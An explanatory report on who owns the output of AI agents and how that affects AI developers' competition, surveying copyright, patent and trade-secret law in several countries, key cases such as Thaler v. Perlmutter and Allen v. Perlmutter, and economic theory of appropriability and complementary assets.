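# Who Owns the Returns from AI Work, and How Ownership Affects the AI Race

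## What there is to own when an AI does the work

Ownership of AI work is the right to control and profit from what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces when given a task. It became a commercial question once AI systems began to act as agents, which are programs that plan a task, use software tools and run for hours or days with little supervision. Agents now write software, prove theorems and design molecules. Several parties contribute to each result, and the law often does not settle which of them owns it. A few companies are competing to build the most capable models, and what they expect to own affects how fast they build, what they keep secret and how much they spend on safety.

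In this report, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. A deployer is a business that builds a product or service on a developer's model. The user is the person or firm that gives the AI a task and receives the output. AI output is whatever the system produces for that task, such as text, code, a design or a proof.

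### One drug candidate, four sources of income

Suppose a biotech firm with a few employees wants a treatment for a rare muscle disease. It subscribes to a deployer's research software, which runs on a model that the deployer rents from a developer. The firm states its goal, and the software's AI agent searches genetic databases and old trial records, picks a protein to target, designs thousands of molecules, ranks them and drafts orders to outside laboratories. One of the molecules works in mice.

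AI agents already do some of the work of early drug research. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a system in which a coordinating agent settles the scope with the user and assigns the analyses to specialist agents, while a reviewing agent checks their methods and claims. The Chinese financial journalist 龙 reported in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that Divergence Labs, a company working on food allergy, obtained about 35,000 antibody designs from Anthropic's model Claude in roughly a month. Early screening found 20 that strip the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells, three of them more effectively than the existing standard drug. An agent's output at this stage is still a hypothesis, as Stanford notes of its own system, and somebody has to pay for the experiments to test it.

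Money can be made at four points. The developer earns access fees. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), lists subscriptions and charges that rise with use. The deployer earns a margin, which is what the biotech firm pays minus the cost of the model and the deployer's other inputs. That margin will be small if the biotech firm could just as well go to the developer directly, and larger if the software comes with data or laboratory connections that the developer lacks.

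The drug itself is potentially worth far more, but most of the money comes late. *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业*, from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 (2026), describes a deal between AstraZeneca and the Chinese drug maker CSPC worth up to $5.33 billion, of which AstraZeneca owed $110 million, about 2 percent, at signing. The rest depends on trials and approvals. A drug typically takes ten years to get from early discovery to clinical results, and AI shortens only the early part.

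The fourth source of income is the knowledge gained during the work, such as which designs failed, which laboratory results contradicted the predictions and where the agent went wrong. 虎嗅网 counts unpublished failures among the large drug companies' scarcest assets. The same knowledge can improve the model. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and reports lessons about how Claude can help and how Anthropic will need to improve it. The contract between a developer and a customer determines whether the developer may learn from the customer's project in this way.

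These roles can change. Friar expects licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to outcomes to "share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery, which would give a developer a stake in the drug as well as a fee. Anthropic has gone further and bought companies. According to Ellis-Taitt (2026), *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, it bought the startup Coefficient Bio in April 2026, for a reported $400 million in stock, and Mithril Medicine in July. Mithril's only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. According to 龙, he used Claude to coordinate contracts, logistics and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took a candidate for a childhood muscular dystrophy from concept to mice in under 18 months, with encouraging first results. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic had been Mithril's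 supplier, and by buying the company it gained the rights to any future income from the drug without a court having to decide who owned them.

### The model, the service and the output

Three different things can have an owner in this story, and arguments about "who owns the AI's work" often run them together.

The model is a file of weights. Its developer controls it mainly by keeping the file on its own machines. The service is running that model on a task, which takes computing capacity that nobody else can use at the same time. The output is information, such as a molecular structure, a ranking or a report, and one firm can use it without leaving less for others.

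A company can give up exclusive control of one of these and still earn from another. Boltz, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes open-source models of biological molecules. It raised $110 million in November 2026 and reports that use by paying customers has grown 50-fold since June, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. This growth doesn't show that Boltz is profitable, but customers evidently pay for a service built around models they could download. The service is also naturally scarce, unlike the output. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that revenue tracks available computing power and that more of it would have brought faster growth. The correlation does not prove that more computing power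 would have increased growth, since a company with growing sales also buys more computers.

Four parties can make a case for a share of the drug candidate. The developer paid to train the model. The deployer assembled the data and tools that turned a general model into a drug-research product. The user chose the disease, pays for the experiments and bears the loss if the molecule fails. The AI system did much of the search and design. AI systems hold no property today, and letting them keep part of what they earn is only a proposal. So as they do more of the work that once justified a human inventor's share, that share has to go to someone else.

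Suppliers of training data are a fifth interested party. They contributed before anyone set the task, often without knowing it. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) calls such data a contested input, meaning a resource whose ownership hardly mattered until AI made it valuable. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in training, and Getty Images has sued Stability AI over its pictures. In medicine, the genetic-testing company 23andMe gave the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline access to customers' genetic data in 2018. Beraja and Yuchtman ask whether a person keeps a claim once a company has pooled and anonymized such data.

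### Why information is hard to sell and easy to copy

An exclusive right is a legal power to stop others from using something. A patent on the molecule would let its holder sue any firm that made or sold the compound, even one that had discovered it independently. A copyright is narrower and stops others only from copying a particular text, image or program. Both rights let the holder charge more by keeping competitors away for a time, but the holder still needs a useful product and customers for it.

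Owners of information depend on legal protection more than owners of a machine or a field do. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard explanation in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Without legal protection, a seller of information loses its monopoly with the first sale, because the buyer can reproduce the information "at little or no cost". The seller could instead keep the information and use it alone, but may be poorly equipped to do so. For example, a biotech firm with three employees cannot run a large clinical trial.

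Even finding a buyer is difficult. A drug company will not pay for the structure of a molecule it has not seen, and once it has seen the structure, it already has what it would have paid for. Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. Complete property rights remove the paradox because the seller can show the structure and still forbid its use. If the rights are incomplete, buyers rely on rough guides, such as the average past value of similar information, so they underpay for the best candidates and overpay for the worst.

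Arrow doubted that any statute could protect information completely, because using it in production reveals part of it and employees take more of it to their next employer. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, a second inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery. In principle, the second inventor should pay for it, and so should anyone who benefits from the second inventor's work. No workable patent law requires payment from all of these people. In the drug example, a rival that learns which protein the agent chose can ask its own agent for a different molecule aimed at the same protein.

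Even when protection works, it funds invention by restricting the use of what was invented. Once information exists, it does the most good when everyone who can benefit from it can use it, at no charge beyond the cost of passing it on. William Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, started from the same property of information, that it is "expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce", and asked how long a patent should last. Economists still use the model in his 1969 book.

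Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate it simply. A firm pursues a project if

*p* × min(*t*, *T*) × *π* ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the patent, *T* the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, *π* the yearly profit under monopoly and *c* the cost of the research. Take invented figures: a project that costs $30 million, has a one-in-ten chance of success and would earn $40 million a year for at least ten years. Each protected year is worth $4 million in expectation. With five years of protection the firm expects $20 million and stays away; with ten it expects $40 million and goes ahead. Patients gain a drug they would not have had. But a second project with the same prospects and a cost of only $10 million would have gone ahead under the five-year patent. For that drug the longer term just means five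 more years of high prices. The best patent length is the one at which the gain from extra inventions equals the loss from longer monopolies on inventions that would have come anyway.

By this logic, cheaper research needs less protection. If agents cut the cost of the first project by half, less than four years of protection would be enough. For drugs, the saving may be smaller than it looks, because trials remain slow and companies almost always file patents before trials begin, so part of the patent term passes during the trials.

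How strongly research responds to patent protection is largely unknown, and Budish and colleagues concluded that "essentially no credible empirical evidence" existed on the size of the response. They reviewed studies of a Japanese reform in 1988, of drug patents in 26 countries and of patent changes in 60 countries over 150 years, none of which found a measurable rise in domestic research. These studies are limited evidence against patents, because firms invent for a world market and one country's reform changes their prospects only a little. Using data from cancer trials, Budish and colleagues calculated that each added year of protection increases research investment by 7 to 24 percent, but this relies on the very strong assumption that shorter trials encourage research only by lengthening the effective patent.

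The broader concept is appropriability, the degree to which whoever creates value can keep it rather than lose it to imitators, customers or suppliers. Exclusive rights, secrecy, scarce computing capacity and a head start all increase it. In *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, Scherer (2014) summarizes the usual argument for patents as the concern that, without some barrier, imitators might enter the market before the inventor has recovered the investment. That argument is weaker where imitation is slow for other reasons.

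### Four legal conditions

For the model, the service or the output, the law can stand in one of four conditions.

- **A clear right for one party.** The biotech firm holds a patent on the molecule that nobody disputes.
- **A clear right for another party.** The software licence validly assigns every molecule to the developer. A drug company still knows whom to pay, but the biotech firm has less reason to spend its own money on experiments.
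- **Clearly no right.** Anyone who learns the structure may make the compound. The firm can at least plan for this, by keeping the structure secret or by moving quickly.
- **An unclear right.** The firm may have a valid patent or may not, and will find out in court after it has spent the money. A would-be copyist faces the same gamble from the other side.

One project can involve several of these conditions at once, since courts treat patents, copyrights and training data differently. Training data is the most obvious example of an unclear right. Beraja and Yuchtman write that AI companies have arguably been betting that courts and regulators will approve their use of it. They add that economists have paid little attention to how innovation proceeds while such rights are disputed.

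### What makes it a race

A race here means competition in which firms gain from being earlier than their rivals, as well as from being good. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch described a contest that was not quite a race. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce the kind of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes at their own expense. The company whose aircraft did best in flying tests received a production contract, and the others lost the money they had spent. If the contract had gone to the first acceptable aircraft instead, each company would also have had to weigh every further week of improvement against the risk of coming second.

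Patents reward being early, since two biotech firms whose agents reach the same molecule a month apart cannot both own it. Among AI developers, the advantage of being early is less formal. Friar describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue and that revenue pays for the next round of computing. If that is right, an early lead helps to finance the next one. Researchers use formal race models to study how large such advantages are and how firms respond to them.

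Ownership could affect three choices that developers make, and a larger reward can shift each choice in either direction. The first is how quickly to invest. A larger reward justifies spending more to reach it sooner. But Arrow showed that a firm already earning monopoly profits gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace the old. He also pointed out that information is the main input into further invention, so a right that rewards one inventor raises costs for later inventors.

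Stronger rights could also either reduce or increase secrecy. Nordhaus listed secrecy among the likely reactions of firms that have no protection, which suggests that stronger rights should make firms more open, especially since a patent requires its holder to publish the invention. But stronger rights also make a discovery more valuable, and so more worth hiding until the patent application is filed. A firm may also prefer to keep permanently secret anything that rivals could not work out from the product.

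Safety spending includes both the money a developer spends and the delay it accepts to test, restrict and secure its models. A firm with large and secure earnings can bear more of both and has more to lose from a disaster. But if the earnings go to whichever firm arrives first, a month of testing shortens a firm's lead by a month, and losing that month matters more when the earnings are larger. The effect of a larger reward on safety therefore depends heavily on whether a firm that takes the extra month still gets a share of the reward.

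## What the law now says about ownership of AI output

For the biotech firm with the promising molecule, copyright may cover the code and reports that its agent wrote, a patent may cover the molecule, and trade secret law may cover the list of failed designs. The rules about human involvement differ for each right and between countries. Almost everywhere, a person can own work that an AI helped to make, but work that an AI made alone usually has no owner under copyright or patent law. Courts have barely begun to decide how to distinguish the two.

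### Copyright when nobody claims to be the author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the US Copyright Office. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner, and stated that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the leading American decision on AI authorship, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects a work only if its author is a human being. A work that fails this human authorship requirement has no copyright for the machine's maker, owner or user to claim.

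The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the judges inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs first to the author and generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, but a machine cannot own property and is not alive. Other provisions mention an author's heirs, signature, nationality and intentions. Together the provisions describe a person, though no single one is a condition of authorship. The court pointed out, for example, that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The Copyright Office had also adopted a human-author rule by 1973, and in 1978 a commission set up by Congress compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. That description fits today's agents badly, but the court had to work out what Congress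 meant in 1976.

Thaler had two fallback arguments. The first relied on the rule for works made for hire, which treats an employer as the author of what its employees write. Companies hold most of their copyrights this way. The court answered that the rule transfers a human creator's right to the employer, and here there was no such right to transfer. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. Most businesses that use AI would want to make some version of this argument, but the court did not decide it because Thaler raised it too late, after telling the Copyright Office more than once that the picture lacked traditional human authorship.

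The decision therefore covers only output for which nobody claims to be the human author. The judges added that copyright can still protect work made with AI if its author is a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". In this report's terms, that person could be a developer, a deployer or a user. Thaler was all three, so the court had no reason to choose among them.

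On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Schneider reported in *The Final Word?* (2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agree with the lower court. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands, but it binds trial courts only in the District of Columbia. Many people mistook the refusal for a ruling that AI works have no copyright. *A recent entry into paradise*, a post on the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz's blog TechnoLlama, cites one social media post to that effect with 10.5 million views.

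The government had urged the Court to refuse the case because little was at stake. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) argued that the case raised no question about how much a human must contribute. In *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, Crouch (2026) noted that the brief quotes the D.C. Circuit's broad phrase about people who use AI, which could cover more users than the Copyright Office has accepted, and that no Copyright Office lawyer signed it. The missing signatures could point to a disagreement inside the government, but the administration was trying to remove Perlmutter from office at the time, which would explain them just as well.

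The D.C. Circuit also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not grant copyright in autonomous output by ordinary legislation. For now, Congress remains free to do so.

### How much human control is enough

Copyright covers a work's expression, meaning its particular words, lines or colours, but not its ideas, which anyone may use. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office applied this distinction to AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Its test is whether a human controlled the expressive elements of the output, which it decides case by case.

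Prompts alone do not meet the test, at least with the technology generally available in early 2025. The Office reasons that a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how it is expressed. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the AI determines the rhymes, words and structure. The Office compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions and would not expect to be the painting's author.

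A person who contributes more can own part of the result. If a user supplies their own drawing and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep the copyright in what they drew. Creatively selecting, arranging or editing AI material can also earn protection, but only for the human contribution. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office accepted copyright in the human-written text and in the author's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. It refused copyright in the individual AI-generated pictures, so other people may reuse one of them but may not reproduce the book. In January 2025 the Office also registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly marked regions of a picture for an AI to redraw. That registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces.

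Copyright arises without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing for infringement. Applicants must identify and disclaim any AI material that is more than trivial. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later it said the number was in the thousands.

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a briefing for Congress updated on 17 November 2026, describes the issue as unsettled and notes that courts need not adopt the Office's interpretation. The main test case is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney in 2022 and won a state art competition with it. He says he entered at least 624 prompts to get an image he liked, then edited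 it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his edits if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined and sued. Allen asked the court for judgment in August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office filed its own request in January 2026. The court had not ruled on either request when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing.

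Allen relies heavily on a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer can be an author even though a machine forms the image, and photographers have long owned pictures that depended on luck. He argues that the law requires only a spark of creativity and that his choices of scene, tone and style supply it. The U.S. Copyright Office replies in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the photographer in the 1884 case had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen's effort does not help him either, because in 1991 the Supreme Court rejected hard work as a basis for copyright. In the Office's view, needing 624 attempts shows how little control he had. The Office also describes a short prompt for a green, owl-shaped pitcher that led to twelve quite different pitchers, and cites Midjourney's warning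 that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake.

This is good evidence about Midjourney in 2022 but much weaker evidence about the tools of 2026. Nothing suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one, and each time he could only accept a whole image or try again. The Office concedes in a footnote that newer models let users edit an image step by step in plain English, and states that the case does not concern them. A current agent can change one paragraph, or one function in a program, and leave the rest alone, so its user can answer the point about randomness. The comparison with a commissioned artist is harder to answer, because a client who sends a painting back ten times with detailed corrections still has not painted it. A decision based on that comparison would apply to almost everyone who directs an AI in words, while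 a decision based on Midjourney's randomness would have little relevance to users of newer tools.

### Software that AI wrote

The dispute matters most for software, where copyright underlies licences, company valuations and takeovers. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, argues that the popular view that AI output has no copyright cannot be reconciled with how much code AI now writes. Microsoft's chief executive said in early 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, and Greg Brockman put the figure at OpenAI at roughly 80 percent. One industry report estimates that AI writes around half of all new code. A survey found that 92.6 percent of developers use an AI assistant at least once a month, though Guadamuz notes that using an assistant is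 not the same as letting it write the code.

Guadamuz suggests that existing law can already protect much of this code. If the popular view were right, he writes, one of the world's most profitable industries would now be in the public domain, and society would have to accept that or change the law.

Under the Copyright Office's position, which is milder in effect than the popular view, a program that mixes human and AI code keeps its copyright in the parts that people wrote and in any creative arrangement of the whole. The companies' published percentages are a poor guide to human control because they don't distinguish between an engineer who designs a program's structure, accepts an AI's version of one function and rewrites another, and someone who asks an agent for a finished app in one sentence. Only the engineer has a reasonable claim under the Office's tests. Google's figure also covers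 only new code, and older human-written code in the same products is still protected.

Guadamuz's worry is stronger for code that people only request. In arguing against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office cites *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989). In that case, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code, and a federal appeals court held that she was not an author. Her role resembled that of a user who is vibe coding, which means describing the desired software to an AI and letting it write the code. If courts follow the Office, the unprotected share of new software will grow as AI agents take over whole tasks.

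That prospect explains why the industry might press for a different rule, but it does not prove that the current one is wrong. The D.C. Circuit told Thaler that an argument about discouraging creative work should be made to Congress. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, predicts that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect. This is plausible for a company whose engineers can point to choices they made themselves, but less plausible for one whose agents work overnight unsupervised.

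The loss would also hurt open-source projects more than many commercial ones. Much commercial software runs on its owner's servers, where competitors cannot see the code and so cannot easily copy it. Open-source projects publish their code and rely on copyright to enforce conditions, such as a duty to share improvements. Those conditions have force because copying without permission would otherwise be illegal, so anyone could copy the unprotected parts and ignore the conditions.

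### Copyright in other countries

Guadamuz also points out that the refusals people usually cite are all American. Some countries have statutes that assign an author even to works without human expression. In the United Kingdom, when a computer generates a work with no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Protection lasts 50 years.

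The section leaves open whether the developer, the deployer or the user made those arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the author of the images shown on screen in a pool video game was the person who had designed the game, not the player. That reasoning could favour developers, although a user who writes a detailed specification contributes more than a player moving a cue. Courts also require a work to be original, which normally means that it reflects its author's creative choices, and it is unclear how a work without a human author can meet that standard.

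In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on section 9(3), and it leaned towards repealing the section unless respondents could show that it did some good. In March 2026 TechnoLlama still listed the section among the rules in force, but only on the assumption that it survives the consultation. Firms that rely on section 9(3) today could lose that right for future works if Parliament repeals it.

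India has a similar provision, and its Copyright Office applied it in 2026 to the same picture that Thaler had tried to register in Washington. This time he named his later system, DABUS, as the author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the Registrar refused registration because DABUS is not a legal person. But the Registrar also found that AI-generated work can be original, and that Thaler was the author under section 2(d)(vi) of the Indian Act because he had caused the work to be created. His application failed because he would not name himself as the author. The US Office had refused registration because he claimed to have contributed nothing, whereas the Indian Registrar set that claim aside and considered what he had done.

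The Indian decision helps ordinary users less than it first appears to. The Registrar stressed that Thaler had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs. With a commercial model, the developer does the first two. Because Thaler had done all three himself, the Registrar did not have to decide between a company that builds a model and a customer who uses it.

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that the user, Li, owned the copyright in a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that Li had exercised his own aesthetic judgment in writing the prompts, setting the technical parameters and adjusting them after seeing early results. It treated the model as a tool and found that the model's developer had no claim because it had never intended to make this particular picture. The court ordered the defendant,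 a blogger who had used the picture to illustrate a poem, to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70).

Later Chinese claimants have lost for lack of evidence. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she had no records showing how she had shaped them and could not reproduce them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim from a user whose only evidence was a reconstruction of the process made afterwards. Users in China therefore have good reason to save every prompt and adjustment, while in the United States, on the Copyright Office's view, even a complete log of prompts would not make the user an author.

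Japan's position is between the two. Under 2024 guidance from its Agency for Cultural Affairs, a user who gives detailed instructions can be the author. The number of attempts does not count by itself, but it can help if the user revised the instructions in response to each result. Allen's claim, based on 624 prompts, might be stronger under that approach, but he would have to disclose the prompts, which he refused to do in the United States.

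The European Union has no special rule for AI output. Its Court of Justice requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, and national courts apply that standard. In 2023, a Prague court refused copyright protection for an image made with OpenAI's DALL-E. The claimant could not prove that he had written the prompt.

### Patents on what an AI invents

These copyright questions matter less to the biotech firm, because a rival can describe the same molecule in its own words. The firm needs a patent to protect the molecule, and a patent requires an inventor.

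Thaler also tested that requirement. He filed patent applications in many countries that named DABUS as the inventor of a beverage container and other inventions. The American appeals court for patents rejected his argument in 2022. The UK Supreme Court rejected it unanimously in December 2023, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the judges did not address the broader question of whether technical advances by an autonomous machine should be patentable. Bird & Bird's *AI Inventorship* lists similar results from Australia, New Zealand, Germany and the European Patent Office. South Africa is the exception. In 2021 it issued the first patent to name an AI as its inventor, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*. However, South Africa grants patents without examining whether applications meet the legal tests, so the grant carries little weight as a legal judgment.

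Thaler also argued that he should own what DABUS invented because he owned DABUS. Property law often works this way for physical things, so the owner of a tree owns its apples. The Artificial Inventor Project, which supports Thaler's cases, acknowledges that the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the principle to intangible property. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* describes how Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected a similar argument about the fruits of property. The Department of Justice took the same view of copyright, arguing that owning the Creativity Machine might make Thaler the owner of a physical print but not of any copyright in it. A developer that wants rights in its customers' output therefore has to obtain them by contract, usually through its terms of service, rather than rely on owning the model.

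Naming a human as the inventor may solve the problem, depending on the country. After losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler tried to name himself as inventor on the basis that he had caused the invention to be made, but the High Court refused that too. The German Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but allowed Thaler to name himself, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

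American practice now follows the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published in November 2025. The test for inventorship is conception, which means that an inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so that only ordinary skill is needed to make it. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The USPTO classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" but are not inventors.

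This guidance replaced a version from February 2024, in which the USPTO applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. Under that test, each person must make a significant contribution to the invention. The USPTO now applies it only between humans, since an AI cannot be a joint inventor. The change could help or hurt a single person working with an AI. The new guidance treats the AI as a tool, which seems to favor the user, but it also requires the user to have conceived the entire invention. Under the old test, a significant contribution was enough.

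Suppose the biotech firm's founder asks for a molecule that treats a muscle disease, and the agent returns a structure that nobody had thought of. Her request stated a goal, but after reading the agent's report she has a definite idea of the molecule and can describe it in detail. The USPTO gives weight to an inventor's ability to do that. Her lawyers would argue that she conceived the invention when she understood it, and a rival would answer that the idea was already complete when it reached her. The USPTO's guidance does not resolve this, and it binds patent examiners but not courts.

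If no human conceived the molecule, nobody can hold a valid American patent on it, and rivals may copy it if they get drug approval and don't infringe other patents. Publishing the structure would generally prevent others from patenting it later. The firm could still seek patents on things its scientists worked out themselves, such as a dose or a way of making the drug, but rivals can often avoid these more easily than a patent on the molecule.

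The defect may go unnoticed for years, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so examiners have little reason to ask where the idea came from. A competitor that wants to copy a profitable drug has a strong reason to investigate. Until one does, the firm's right would be unclear, even though the basic rule that an inventor must be human is among the clearest in this area.

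### Trade secrets and other people's copyrights

Trade secret law does not require an author or inventor. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In the EU, the holder is whoever lawfully controls the information. Protection does not depend on how the information was produced, so a list of failed molecules qualifies whether a chemist or an AI agent compiled it. Of the three rights, only trade secret protection applies to fully autonomous output in nearly the same way as to human work.

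Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent. It covers theft and breaches of confidence, but it does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or reverse-engineering a product. AI makes independent discovery more likely, because two firms can put the same question to the same model. Secrecy also works better for a record of failures than for a drug, which chemists can analyse once it is on sale.

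Output that nobody owns can still infringe someone else's copyright. According to the Congressional Research Service, a copyright holder must prove that the AI program copied the holder's work and that the output is substantially similar to it. Disney and Universal have sued Midjourney over images of their film characters. Imitating an artist's general style is usually lawful.

The owners of training data have had less success in claiming that training itself is unlawful. They have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that Anthropic's and Meta's training of models on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. Anthropic still agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement because it had also kept a library of pirated books, which the judge in its case did not excuse. The judges disagreed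 about whether authors can object that lawful AI-written books will flood the market and compete with theirs. The judge in Meta's case thought this objection could defeat a fair-use defence. If a higher court agreed with him, authors would have a strong claim to be paid for training.

The table shows the law as of December 2026. "Autonomous" means no human contributed to the expression or conceived the invention, and "assisted" means a human did part of that work.

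| Right | Jurisdiction | Who owns autonomous output | Who owns assisted output | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | United States | Nobody | The human author, for the human contribution only | High for autonomous work; low for heavily prompted work while *Allen* is pending |
| Copyright | United Kingdom | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | The human author | Low for autonomous work: developer or user unclear, repeal possible |
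| Copyright | India | The person who caused the work to be created | Same person, or the human author | Low: one Copyright Office decision, no ruling between developer and user |
| Copyright | China | Probably nobody | The user, with proof of creative choices | Medium: courts differ on what proof is enough |
| Copyright | Japan | Nobody | The user, if the instructions were creative enough | Medium: rests mainly on official guidance |
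| Copyright | European Union | Probably nobody | The human author, for free and creative choices | Medium: few decisions |
| Patent | United States | Nobody | The human who conceived the invention, or that person's employer | High that an inventor must be human; low on what counts as conception |
| Patent | United Kingdom | Nobody, on current rulings | The human inventor, or that person's employer | High that owning the AI is not enough |
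| Patent | Germany | Unclear, since a person who prompted the AI may be named | The human inventor, or that person's employer | Medium |
| Trade secret | United States and EU | Whoever lawfully holds the information and keeps it secret | Same | High, until the secret gets out or a rival finds it independently |

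## How firms capture returns when legal rights are weak

Much AI output may have no owner, but the companies that sell it are growing fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Long before AI, economists studied how firms in many industries earn good returns without relying much on patents or copyrights.

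### Imitation and complementary assets

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why innovating firms often earn little from an innovation while customers and imitators benefit. One of his cases was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI began selling in the United States in 1973. EMI was out of the business about eight years later. Hospitals needed training, repairs and technical support for such a complicated machine, and competitors such as General Electric already had the staff and the customers.

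Teece's explanation begins with how easily others can imitate an innovation. His later restatement, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, attributes this mainly to the nature of the technology and how well legal protection works in practice. For example, a process used inside a locked factory is hard to copy even without a patent, but a gadget that any engineer can take apart needs legal protection to prevent copying.

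Profit also depends on who holds the complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as factories, distribution, repair staff or computing capacity. Anyone can rent some of these, but others are scarce and useful mainly for one kind of product, like a service network for hospital scanners. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Complementary assets easy to obtain | Complementary assets scarce |
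|---|---|---|
| **Imitation is hard** | The innovator keeps most of the profit | The innovator and the holder of the assets bargain over it |
| **Imitation is easy** | Competition passes most of the gain to customers | The holder of the assets takes most of the profit |

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel consider the interaction between the two conditions critical in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*. Scarce assets protect an innovator that owns them, but one that lacks them, like EMI, does better to buy them or sign up a partner before imitators arrive.

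Timing complicates this, because at first nobody knows which version of a new product will become the standard, or what Teece calls the dominant design. Until one emerges, a follower can copy the pioneer's version and improve on it, and an expensive asset built for one version may become useless. Once the design settles, firms compete more on cost and scale, and complementary assets matter more. AI products have not settled yet. Within a few years, the main product for programmers has gone from code completion to chat to agents that take over whole tasks.

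### A software seller and a frontier developer

A small company that sells appointment software to dental clinics might have AI agents write all of its code from general instructions. In the United States, the code may therefore have no copyright. A rival could subscribe for a month, note what the program does and have its own agent write another with the same functions. Copyright wouldn't prevent this even if the code had an owner, because the rival copies the functions and not the code.

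If the business can rent everything else it needs, such as web hosting and online payments, competition will push the software's price towards the cost of running it, and the clinics will get most of the benefit. But if clinics insist on software that connects to their patient records, the supplier of the records system can add its own appointment feature and take the market. The small company's best chance is to make a deal with that supplier while no other product is as good as its own.

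The lack of copyright matters to this company mainly if the code leaks or if the company has to install it on customers' machines.

A frontier developer, meaning one that trains models close to the limit of current ability, is harder to place in the table. Copying its model's weights requires a break-in or a disloyal employee, but the model's abilities are easier to reproduce. Every customer can see what the model can do, and rivals can work towards the same abilities through their own research or by studying its answers.

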